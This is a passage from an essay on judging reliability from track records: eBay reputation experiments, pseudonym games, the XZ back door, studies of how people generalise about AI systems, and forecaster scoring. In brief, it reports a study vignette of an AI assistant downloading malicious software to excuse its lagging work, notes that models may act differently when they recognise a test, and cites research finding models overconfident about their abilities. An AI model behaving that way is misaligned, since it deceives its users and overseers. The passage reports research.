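The same dealer packed and posted everything, so the experiment measured how much buyers will pay for a good reputation, not whether a good reputation predicts good service. Anyone who bought from a new account got the same service at a lower price. Buyers could not have known this, so the extra they paid for an established reputation was a kind of insurance.

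The premium was about $1.20 on the median lot, which sold for $14.99. A seller who took the money and sent nothing would save at most about $15, equal to the premium on twelve or thirteen later sales. If one fraud were enough to destroy a seller's reputation, anyone planning to trade for years would lose by cheating.

A second experiment casts some doubt on that condition. The researchers bought lots from three of the new accounts and left one or two negative comments on each account. They then sold 35 more pairs of lots to compare these accounts with new ones that had no negatives. The accounts with negatives sold 40% of their lots and the clean ones 46%, a difference that could easily be chance in such a small sample. There was also no sign that buyers paid less to the accounts with negatives. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the overall score beside each lot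 and never opened the comments.

If so, the buyers were ignoring useful evidence. Resnick and colleagues report figures from a day of real eBay sales in 1999, counting any neutral or negative feedback as a problem. Among sellers with 5 to 20 positives, those with no earlier problem had problems in 0.7% of sales, while those with exactly one earlier problem had problems in 2.5%. Among sellers with at least 500 positives, one earlier problem made no detectable difference. A complaint is therefore stronger evidence about a seller with a short record than about one with a long record.

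### Names that cost nothing

Reputation also fails to restrain people who can abandon a bad name and start again under a new one. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models this as a game in which randomly paired players each choose to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. In every round, some players leave and newcomers replace them.

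When players cannot change their names, they can all cooperate except with those who cheated in the previous round, and this is enough to deter cheating. When names are free, a cheat can come back the next day as a newcomer. Established players therefore have to treat every newcomer badly for a while, so that starting again is unattractive. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. They prove that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better. If a tenth of the players are replaced in each round, the average payoff per round falls from 1 to

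$$1 - \frac{0.1}{2 - 0.1} \approx 0.95.$$

The total loss is small, but it falls on newcomers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. In one case, an online group for parents of premature babies discovered that a member had been deceiving them for months. The group began checking that people really had premature babies, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

One alternative Friedman and Resnick consider is an entry fee for each new name, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may exclude honest people who are poor. They prefer an intermediary that gives each person one permanent pseudonym per community without revealing who is behind it.

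Tan's more than two years of useful work were a form of dues. In the model, dues deter cheating because the maximum gain from cheating is the same in every round, so the dues can be set to outweigh it. A back door into a large share of the world's servers was presumably worth far more to the attacker than the labour. When the plan failed, the attacker lost the name Jia Tan and, as far as is publicly known, little else. Permanent pseudonyms would have stopped one person from posing as Tan, Kumar and Ens, but they would have done less against an organisation with enough staff to put a different person behind each name.

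### Reputations that fade

Reputations can also fade among people who keep the same name. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) studied parties whose conduct others see only through imperfect signs. A courier's customers, for example, see that a parcel is late but not whether the firm cut corners. They proved that such a party cannot permanently keep a reputation for behaviour it would have no incentive to choose if everyone knew its true motives.

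Roughly, this is because a strong reputation tempts a firm to act in ways that destroy that reputation. Customers who trust the courier will blame a late parcel on traffic, so the firm can cut corners more safely. But as the late parcels add up, customers eventually learn what sort of firm it is.

It can take a long time to learn from a track record that someone is dishonest. Suppose an honest courier delivers 5% of parcels late and one that cuts corners delivers 10% late. A customer who starts out 99% sure that a corner-cutting courier is honest would typically need to see about 220 parcels before thinking it equally likely to be honest or cutting corners.

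Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's theory to people such as financial gurus, whose private information is unreliable. Because an honest guru is sometimes wrong, a dishonest one can mislead investors repeatedly without being fully found out. This is compatible with the result of Cripps and colleagues, since the probability that the guru is honest can keep falling without reaching zero, and a dishonest guru may make plenty of money in the meantime.

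Tan benefited from the same kind of noise. When the sabotaged version of XZ caused errors in March 2024, Tan published a correction with a plausible but false explanation. New versions of legitimate programs have errors too, so the errors alone did not look like an attack.

### Conduct that does separate friends from enemies

Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) note that a kept promise is evidence of honesty if an opportunist would probably have broken it. Keeping a promise that requires no sacrifice is therefore not evidence of honesty, whether the promise comes from a neighbour or an AI company. Good conduct is most informative when the party could have gained a lot by cheating and did not expect anyone to notice.

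Tan's 14 months of direct access provided few such occasions, because an attacker would have lost little by waiting as long as the access looked secure. Honesty is informative only when an enemy would have a reason to cheat then rather than later.

Raising the stakes slowly is one way to create such a reason. Suppose an enemy can steal whatever others entrust to them, and each honest round increases the sum by 10%. If there is a 20% chance of the relationship ending before the next round, waiting one round is worth only 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 times as much as stealing immediately, so an enemy will steal at the start, while the sum is small. If the sum grew tenfold each round, waiting would be worth eight times as much as stealing immediately, and every enemy would wait. Tan's promotion was a jump like the tenfold increase, because Tan went from proposing changes that Collin reviewed to adding code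 that nobody had to approve.

Power is often hard to divide into small steps, though. A project can instead limit what even a trusted person can do alone, for example by requiring a second person to approve every change, including a maintainer's. This rule would have made the attack on XZ harder, but perhaps not impossible. Tan hid the back door among test files that reviewers would not normally read closely, and the only other maintainer was Collin.

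## Judging an AI system from a few answers

Lasse Collin had more than two years of Jia Tan's work to judge by, but people often decide how far to rely on an AI system after seeing it answer a handful of questions. Many of these systems run on a large language model, a program that is trained on vast amounts of text and can draft a letter, solve an equation or summarise a contract. Users cannot try it on every task, so they have to guess from a few answers how it will do on the rest.

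### Guessing one answer from another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make these guesses. They define the human generalization function, *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*), as the probability a person gives to model *f* answering question *x* correctly after seeing its answer to a different question *x′*.

Researchers recruited people online and asked each one how likely a language model was to answer a particular question correctly. Each person then saw how a model had answered another question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models, on subjects from law to logic puzzles. The survey collected 18,972 judgements.

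In a pilot survey with randomly paired questions, most respondents did not revise their estimates. A right answer about a television sitcom, for example, is unlikely to change how well people expect an AI system to do arithmetic. To avoid collecting thousands of unchanged estimates, the researchers trained a small language model to find pairs likely to change people's estimates, and used more of those.

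They then used the trained model to predict people's reactions to 10,000 random pairs. The average predicted chance that a person would change their belief was 0.46 when the first answer was wrong and 0.32 when it was right. Because these are model estimates rather than observed rates, the gap between them is probably more reliable than either figure. It makes sense for people who expect mostly right answers to react more to wrong ones, because wrong answers give them more new information.

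### A model that can do only the harder calculus

Expectations like these can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Almost no one has this pattern of skills, so a user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may well assume it can solve simpler, single-variable problems too.

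Suppose the user has 100 questions of each kind.

| | What the user gives it | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | Arithmetic only | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Second model | All three kinds | 200 | 100 | 67% |

The second model can answer everything the first can and more, but its answers are less reliable for this user. Whether the user is worse off depends on how much damage a wrong answer does. If each right answer saves $1 of work and each wrong one does *c* dollars of damage, the first model is worth $100 and the second is worth 200 − 100*c* dollars, so the second is the worse choice once a wrong answer costs more than $1. One test question in single-variable calculus would have revealed the gap.

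Vafa and colleagues prove that if one model can answer everything another can, and neither gets everything right or everything wrong, there is always some way of choosing questions that makes the better model perform worse. The proof does not show that people choose questions that way, so the researchers also compared people's expectations with the answers of eight real models.

### Where the strongest model did worst

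The models are now history. They ranged from Alpaca, a small research model, to GPT-4, which was the strongest of the eight. Vafa and colleagues scored each one by how well people's expectations matched its answers:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{average of } \left[\,y\,b + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)\,\right]}{\text{average of } \left[\,y + \alpha(1-y)\,\right]}$$

Here *y* is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if not, and *b* is the estimated probability that people gave to the model answering correctly. Relying on a wrong answer is α times as bad as missing a right one. A person with a given α should rely on the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99.

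| Model | Score at a 50% threshold | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, so that people rely on them too much when mistakes have serious consequences.

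The result is weaker than it sounds. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on questions that the model got wrong, so it is close to the average doubt that people had about those questions. People gave both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering questions that the model failed. The difference between the two models is about one percentage point, estimated from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so it may be chance. The score is also divided by the number of mistakes available, so making fewer mistakes does not improve GPT-4's score. Someone who used GPT-4 for everything could still have suffered fewer serious errors than someone who used Alpaca for everything. The safer conclusion is that people were no better at foreseeing the failures of the strongest model than those of much weaker ones.

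For example, Llama-2 was given a description of football players swapping positions and correctly answered where one of them ended up. People who saw this became more confident that it would correctly answer an almost identical question about the players, but it got that question wrong.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a similar conclusion from theory. In their model, a worker divides limited effort among projects and puts less into each one when the AI seems more capable. A larger AI improves the joint result if the worker judges it accurately, but it can worsen the result over some range of sizes if the worker overrates it, because the worker then withdraws effort too fast. The model offers a possible explanation for the harm but doesn't measure how common it is.

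### Mistakes on tasks that people find easy

The calculus example depends on people assuming that what is hard for them is hard for a machine. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested this assumption with 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. They measured how hard each question was by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% of the questions correctly, compared with 67% for the adults. It got about a fifth of the questions wrong at every level of difficulty for humans.

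People predicting ChatGPT's performance expected it to score about 90% on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest. Their average prediction of 80% was nearly right, but they overrated it on easy questions and underrated it on hard ones.

The researchers then told people whether ChatGPT had answered one question correctly and asked them to revise their prediction for a different, hard question. For each extra percentage point of difficulty in the first question, a success raised the prediction by a further 0.164 points, and a failure lowered it by 0.076 points less. A success on one of the experiment's hard questions therefore raised the prediction about 13 points more than a success on an easy one, and a failure lowered it about 5 points less. The first question's difficulty for humans should not have affected these revisions, because it did not predict ChatGPT's answers.

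More experience helped only partly. In another experiment, 117 people each made 60 choices between a human and an AI, and saw after each choice whether the one they had picked succeeded. Humans got 78% of the easy tasks and 23% of the hard ones right, while the AI got 66% of both. The best policy was to choose humans for easy tasks and the AI for hard ones. In a final round of 20 tasks, this would give 14.4 successes on average, against 13.2 for always choosing the AI. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of people chose it for every task and 55% found the best policy. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 15% chose it for every task and 73% found the best policy.

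Dreyfuss and Raux predicted that people who assume an AI finds the same tasks hard that humans do would use it for everything or nothing. Some did, but even with the humanlike version, more than half used it for the right tasks and not the others. People can apparently learn an unfamiliar pattern of skills if they see enough results and the tasks are clearly labeled.

The researchers also studied Dewey, a real chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and children. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its useless answers. One group saw mistakes a person might have made, while the other saw equally useless answers further off the point. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, a reply about where to install the seat is a more reasonable mistake than one about brands of baby food. Of the parents who saw the less reasonable mistakes, 39% then chose a link to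 the chatbot over a link to some articles, compared with 49% in the other group.

Dewey usually gave useful answers, so Dreyfuss and Raux regard the stronger reaction as a mistake. Another reason to agree with them is that a plausible wrong answer does more damage than an obviously irrelevant one. A parent who asks about car seats and reads about baby food will notice immediately, but may act on a wrong answer that seems plausible.

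### A test that found no such effect

A newer experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), seems to conflict with this. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting data from 577 American adults. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from three boxes in a line to seven boxes with a fork. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it produced the right diagram.

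Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. They averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, which is not a clear difference (p = 0.16).

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Dreyfuss and Raux found a fairly small effect of difficulty after failures, and Anthis and colleagues varied only the failures. A 5-point drop in the expected success rate is worth about 2.5 cents on a 50-cent reward, while Anthis and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a difference of about 5 cents. They could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Dreyfuss and Raux found. They did find that participants' ratings of how useful they expected AI to be fell further after errors on easy tasks.

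Participants in the newer study also saw ten results instead of one, with all the errors at one end of the scale. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an odd pattern of skills once they can see it clearly. For example, people readily use calculators, which are superhuman at arithmetic but can't do anything else.

The small effect of the number of errors is more surprising. Someone who did not mind risk and expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen would have bid 45 cents after one error, 35 after three and 25 after five, a drop of 20 cents. Real bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so bids may have been low because they doubted themselves as well as the tool. Self-doubt does not explain as easily why bids fell so little.

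### From one task to the next

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found the same sluggishness with a different method. The researchers gave 240 people three tasks in varying order, each with ten rounds. In every round, participants either answered alone or let an AI assistant answer, then saw both the correct answer and the AI's. The assistant was scripted to be right 30% of the time at finding grammatical errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures.

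Participants changed their estimates of the AI system's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayesian updating required. Suppose someone expects 70% accuracy, as confidently as if they had already seen seven right answers out of ten. They then see three right answers in ten rounds of grammar. Bayesian updating would lower their estimate to (7 + 3)/20, or 50%. Someone who moved half as far would still expect 60%, twice the true rate of 30%.

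Estimates also carried over between tasks. A participant who finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues call this irrational because a rational person would start afresh with each task, but that standard seems too strict. Spotting grammatical errors and planning a trip both require a system to read carefully, so success at one is some evidence about the other. The scripted accuracies were unrelated, but participants could not have known that. It would be a mistake to keep assuming that the skills go together after seeing that they do not, yet *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people still expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated after evidence to the contrary.

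Estimates carried over here, while most of the random pairs in the pilot survey by Vafa and colleagues changed nothing. The two results are compatible, because a single answer should shift an estimate by only a few points. If a third of that carried over, the change would be about one point, which few people would bother to report. After ten answers the effect is large enough to notice.

### From one system to all of them

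People also generalise from one AI system to others. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, report 13 preregistered studies of this with 3,724 participants. In one, people read a news story about the state of Arkansas cutting a disabled woman's home care from 56 to 32 hours a week. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. The first group then rated how likely an algorithm doing the same job in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, and the second group rated a person doing that job. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was about the same in a sample of people who worked or had trained in technology.

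Longoni and colleagues call this algorithmic transference, and attribute it to a belief that algorithms are much alike. The students of 1983 who generalised more readily about another university than about their own seem to have made a similar assumption. Everyone in these comparisons read about a failure, so the gap could mean that people already expected less of algorithms. But in a further study, some participants were told that different contractors trained the algorithms in different states and that the results had little in common. Among them the gap almost disappeared, with averages of 4.64 for the algorithm and 4.45 for the person, which supports the similarity explanation.

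The gap also disappeared when people read that the second algorithm would only assist a person, who would make the final decision. This reaction is reasonable if the person checks the calculations, but less so if they overrate the algorithm and stop checking, as the workers in Qi and Wang's theory do.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) studied bad conduct instead of incompetence, and included comparison groups who read about harmless behaviour. In the bad-conduct story, an assistant downloads malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. Participants rated how likely the assistant's whole group was to act immorally, again from 1 to 7.

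| Assistant in the story | Group rated | After harmless conduct | After bad conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot (study 1) | Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human (study 1) | Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AI called Ezal (study 2) | All AIs | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Human called Ezal (study 2) | All humans | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first study, with 720 participants, one bad assistant, whether AI or human, made people think worse of its whole group, and the effect did not differ significantly between AIs and humans. In the second, with 684, a bad AI made people think worse of all AIs, but a bad human barely changed their opinion of humanity, which Manoli and colleagues call a double standard.

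They acknowledge that their first study is in tension with the work of Longoni and colleagues, who found that people generalised more from algorithms than from humans in the same job. The conflict is mild, because the chatbots' ratings rose more than the human assistants' (1.19 points against 0.82) and the difference came close to significance (p = 0.07). "Double standard" may also be too harsh a name for the second result. Participants had known people all their lives but had much less experience of AIs, so one dishonest AI should change their view of AIs more than one dishonest person changes their view of people. After reading about the bad AI, participants still rated AIs as less likely than humans to act immorally.

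### Copies and competitors

Whether generalising from one AI system to another is a mistake depends mainly on how the two are related. Copies of a model are far more alike than two clerks who went to the same school, because the copies have identical weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. If one copy misreads a rule about disability benefits, every other copy with the same instructions will probably misread it too. Their answers may differ slightly, because many systems choose their words partly at random.

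The effect of a shared fault can be put into numbers. Suppose that a fraction *p* of systems have a certain serious fault, and that the correlation between two systems is *r*, where 0 means that their faults are unrelated and 1 means that they always share them. If the first system turns out to have the fault, the probability that the second has it too is

$$p + r(1-p).$$

With an invented base rate of 10%, the results are as follows.

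| Relation between the systems | Assumed correlation | Chance that the second has the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 1 | 100% |
| Different makers, similar training | 0.3 | 37% |
| Nothing in common | 0 | 10% |

The middle row is the hardest to judge. Developers train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods, so many models probably share some faults. Other faults come from one company's choices. So when one company's model fails, it is worth testing other companies' models for the same fault, but the failure is a poor reason to assume they have it.

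Longoni and colleagues argue that government algorithms are unlikely to resemble one another, because agencies build their own or hire different contractors. If so, the participants who inferred so much about an algorithm in Kentucky from one in Arkansas were mistaken, though they would have been right if both states had bought the same system. When a news story doesn't say who made the algorithm, readers can't tell whether the inference is justified. As government offices come to use the same few general-purpose models, broad distrust after a single failure will become more reasonable.

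The same reasoning limits what people can learn from a model's popularity. A million satisfied users provide a long track record for a single model. That record applies to a new user's copy if the task is the same, but it is weak evidence about another company's model.

### What to sample before relying on a system

Someone deciding whether to rely on a system should test it on the task they want done, because success at a harder or more impressive task is weak evidence that it can do this one. The best sample is usually a random selection of real past cases whose correct answers are known. Cases picked by the seller and clever puzzles found online may be unrepresentative because of how they were chosen.

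Suppose a shop owner wants a model to answer customers' emails. The owner could take 60 old emails, 20 each about deliveries, opening hours and refunds, and compare the model's replies with what the shop should have said. If the model makes four mistakes, all about refunds, it is right 93% of the time overall but only 80% of the time on refunds. The owner would do better to have a person answer refund emails and let the model answer the others than to trust or reject the model entirely. The sample should include simple emails too, because a model may fail at things people find easy.

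Three or four trials reveal very little. If a model fails in 5% of cases, three random trials have a 14% chance of including at least one failure, and ten have a 40% chance.

The number of cases a user needs to check depends on how bad a mistake would be. If relying on a wrong answer is 99 times as bad as missing a right one, the user needs an accuracy of 99%. By the rule of three, supporting that figure takes about 300 random cases without an error. Few people will check 300 answers before they start, but they can begin with work where mistakes do little harm, or keep checking every answer that matters.

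Some of the checks should repeat a case in different words, since Llama-2 could answer one version of the football question and fail another. Repeating a case shows whether a success depended on the wording, but five versions of one email still count as one case when estimating how often the model is right.

Asking a model whether it can do the job is unreliable. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that the models it tested were overconfident about which tasks they could complete. All remained overconfident after repeated failures, though some, particularly Anthropic's Claude models, became considerably less so.

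A written tally also helps, because people who rely on their impressions adjust too slowly and bring in expectations from other tasks. The tally should include ordinary work as well as formal tests, in case the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. It should also record which version of the model gave each answer, since results from an old version, like miles driven with Waymo's old software, may not apply to a new one.

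## Forecasters and their past accuracy

A shop owner who tests a language model on old emails already knows the right replies. Two economists who disagree about next year's inflation are harder to judge, because nobody knows the answer yet and most people cannot follow the argument. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson (his term is "novice") can reasonably choose between such rivals.

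Goldman considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' own arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including degrees and licences), signs of bias, and past success. A novice usually can't check the premises of a technical argument, though it may be informative if one expert answers every objection and the other answers none. Degrees and licences depend on the judgment of other experts. Bias is easier to spot. In a study he cites of research on cancer drugs, 38% of reports with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. But both experts may have something to gain, or a whole field may share a bias.

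Counting experts is risky because they may be copying one another. If experts X and Y both believe a claim, the likelihood ratio for their agreement is

$$\frac{P(X \text{ believes it, if true})}{P(X \text{ believes it, if false})} \times \frac{P(Y \text{ agrees with } X\text{, if true})}{P(Y \text{ agrees with } X\text{, if false})}.$$

If Y accepts whatever X says, the second fraction is 1, so Y's agreement adds nothing, and neither would the agreement of a thousand more followers. The same is true if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as Y is no more likely to follow X when X is right than when X is wrong.

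Goldman thinks that past success may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can check some answers they couldn't have worked out themselves, because a question can become easier with time. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to check. Similarly, a driver who can't fix an engine can tell whether a mechanic's repair worked. Success is unlikely to be luck when there were many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right medicine out of thousands. Experts who have proved themselves can then vouch for their students and colleagues.

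Goldman concedes that novices can only occasionally find such records. A juror, for instance, can't look up how often each expert witness has been right. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* goes further, questioning whether laypeople can reliably settle these disputes by assessing the experts. Forecasting should be one of the easier cases, because the answers eventually become public.

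### Coady's objection

Anyone who looks up a record has to trust whoever kept it. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady argued in 1992 that trust of this kind can't rest on induction. According to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, his main target was Hume's view that people believe reports because they have found that reports usually match the facts. Coady replied that nobody has checked nearly enough reports. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he points out that many of us have never seen a baby born, or examined the circulation of the blood or the geography of the world. He concluded that testimony is a basic source of knowledge, like perception or memory.

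Goldman suggests that children may have better evidence than Coady allows. A small child hears adults talk about the cat or the toy under the piano, and can see both the object and the adult looking at it, so the child learns early that people usually talk about things they are in a position to know. But he notes that babies may have to assume that speakers are describing what they see in order to work out what the words mean, in which case they could not have learned it this way.

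He also argues that a novice can choose between experts without settling this dispute. Even if everyone's word deserves some trust without a record, two experts who contradict each other can't both be right, so the novice needs evidence about these two in particular. This seems correct. Coady's objection is strong against anyone who claims to have verified testimony in general, but a forecaster's record is much smaller, and a sceptical reader can check a sample of it against old newspapers.

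### Scoring a forecast

In a commentary for Project Syndicate, the psychologist Philip Tetlock described two views of famous pundits. Optimists think competition weeds out those with bad records. Sceptics think the media prefer people who say what audiences want to hear, so famous pundits could even be less accurate than obscure ones. Testing these views requires scoring pundits' predictions, which is impossible when a pundit says only that a war "could well" break out. To be scored, forecasters have to give probabilities for events with clear deadlines.

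The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better.

| Question | Forecast | Happened? | Squared error |
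|---|---|---|---|
| Will the central bank raise rates by June? | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| Will peace talks resume this year? | 70% | No | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| Will the minister resign by March? | 20% | No | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| Will the canal reopen by May? | 60% | Yes | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| Average | | | 0.175 |

Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25, so this forecaster did somewhat better. If the forecaster had been certain that the talks would resume, that one mistake would have scored 1 instead of 0.49 and raised the average to about 0.30.

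The score rewards honesty. If an event really has probability *q* and a forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. The second term depends only on the question. Someone who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads on every toss would score 0.25, while someone who predicts a 1% chance of rain every day in a desert where it rains on 1% of days would score about 0.01. Brier scores are therefore comparable only between people who answered the same questions, or equally hard ones.

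### The Good Judgment Project

IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, began a four-year forecasting tournament in 2011. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers helped lead one of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events, mostly less than a year ahead. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner describe the results in their book *Superforecasting* (2015).

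The project picked its best forecasters by their scores and ignored their reputations. After the first year it took about 60 of its 2,800 volunteers, roughly the top 2%, called them superforecasters and put them into teams with one another. Their first-year Brier score was 0.25, against 0.37 for everyone else. (The project added up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the score, so answering 50% every time would earn 0.5.)

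That gap is weak evidence by itself, because the project chose these people for their low scores. Their results in later years are a better test. About 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% from one year to the next, compared with about 2% expected by chance. Across forecasters generally, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was about 0.65.

Forecasters' accuracy persists far more than fund managers' performance does. Investors' money does not erode a forecaster's advantage, and a forecaster's predictions in a given year do not all depend on one market.

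### Correcting an impressive first year

A correlation of 0.65 still leaves plenty of room for luck. People with outstanding scores in one year have usually been both skilful and lucky, and the luck does not carry over, so on average they do less well the next year. This is regression to the mean, and it works in the other direction for people with terrible scores. If scores are about equally spread out in both years, the best simple prediction is

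$$\text{expected next score} = \text{average} + r \times (\text{this year's score} - \text{average}),$$

where *r* is the correlation between the two years.

Suppose a newcomer scores 0.17 when the average is 0.37. The expected score for the following year is 0.37 − 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.24. The newcomer is probably very good, but about a third of the 0.20 lead was luck.

The correction should be larger for a shorter record. If the correlation of 0.65 came from years with 100 questions each, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a correlation of about 0.16 between scores on two sets of ten similar questions. Somebody who scored 0.17 on ten questions should expect about 0.34 on the next ten, barely better than average.

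The superforecasters as a group did not regress. By this formula their lead of 0.12 should have shrunk to about 0.08 in the second year, but it grew. Tetlock and Gardner attribute this to the superforecasters now having able teammates and a title to live up to. Their later scores therefore reflect teamwork and motivation as well as individual skill, and a superforecaster working alone might do worse.

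### Garfinkel's list

Unlike forecasters in tournaments, most public thinkers never agree to let others score them, so critics have to piece their records together from old writings. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) does this for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did more than anyone to develop the argument that advanced AI might wipe out humanity. A few months before Garfinkel wrote, Yudkowsky had published an essay suggesting that this was now almost certain and that people could only hope to "die with dignity".

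Garfinkel also takes the danger seriously, and put the chance of such a catastrophe this century at a low-to-middle single-digit percentage. He argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other clever person who has thought about the subject for a long time. He offered these examples.

| Yudkowsky's view | Date | Garfinkel's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and cause human extinction by default | Up to 1999 | Wrong |
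| His own small team would build an AI beyond human level, probably around 2008 or 2010 | 2001 | Wrong |
| A few programmers with little computing power could suddenly create an AI that takes over the world | 2008 | Overconfident and probably wrong |
| The early arguments for an AI catastrophe were close to decisive | Early 2010s | Overconfident |
| Theorems about rational choice ("coherence arguments") strongly support worries about AI | Mid-2010s | Overrated |

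He also complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this mixed record into account.

Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked" in a heading and wrote that a fuller survey would surely give a more positive impression. After readers objected, he explained how he had chosen them. While reading old papers and mailing lists to learn the field's history, he had come to think that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage, and he wrote down the first examples that came to mind. He then realised that they could easily be a biased sample, but he did not want to spend the time on a thorough count, so he dropped the claim that they were representative. He called it a significant oversight not to have explained this in the post, and agreed that the post had not done enough to support its main conclusion. He also said he might now remove the last example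 in the table.

A list like this has some value despite its obvious selection effect. Garfinkel kept meeting people who thought Yudkowsky had an exceptionally good record, and a few serious misses are a fair answer to anyone who has heard only of the successes. But the list can't show how often Yudkowsky is wrong. One commenter imagined hiring an investigator to dig up everything bad a widely admired woman had done. If the worst findings were milder than expected, the report should raise one's opinion of her.

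### Whether youthful predictions count

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, made the sharpest criticism of Garfinkel's post. In the comments, he compared the nanotechnology example to digging up somebody's old school essays. Yudkowsky was about 20 at the time, and Habryka thought that part of the text dated from when he was 17. Habryka himself had believed at school that any given nuclear power station was quite likely to explode in a given year. Most people never publish their foolish early opinions, so critics can use such opinions only against people who were honest enough to publish them. Yudkowsky had also disowned his writing from before 2002 and published a long series of essays about his mistakes.

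Garfinkel replied that Yudkowsky had thought hard about nanotechnology, and that fear of it was a large part of why he founded an institute and gave it years of his life. Garfinkel added that this earlier view closely resembled Yudkowsky's present one, since in both cases Yudkowsky was far more confident than most people that a new technology would soon kill everyone. He read the essays mainly as an account of why Yudkowsky had been slow to see that AI was dangerous, and could not find one that drew lessons for forecasting from the failed dates. Habryka pointed to a later passage that he took as acknowledging such lessons, in which Yudkowsky mentions not having known about cognitive biases or the value of probability distributions.

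A wrong prediction still counts after the forecaster retracts it, but the retraction makes a repeat less likely, so the early misses should count only a little. He also made the first two within the same few years as a young man, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two about how he thinks now.

The later examples would be better evidence of Yudkowsky's present judgment, but people still dispute them. The 2008 view comes from a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected slower progress spread across many projects. Garfinkel thinks the importance of huge amounts of data and computing power has favoured Hanson. The writer Gwern Branwen thinks the opposite, because simple, general programs have taken over one field after another, much as Yudkowsky expected. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought Hanson had done better on how gradual and widespread progress would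 be, but that Hanson's predictions of when AI would arrive looked bad.

Yudkowsky did not have time to check the post before it appeared. His earlier remarks help explain why the argument was so hard to settle. He had written that naming particular years was a harmful habit. When Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, asked what he had predicted between 2008 and 2015 about the abilities AI would gain on the way to human level, he could not think of much, and he did not believe such details were usually predictable. That may be reasonable, but it leaves outsiders with few clear predictions to score.

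### Originality and accuracy

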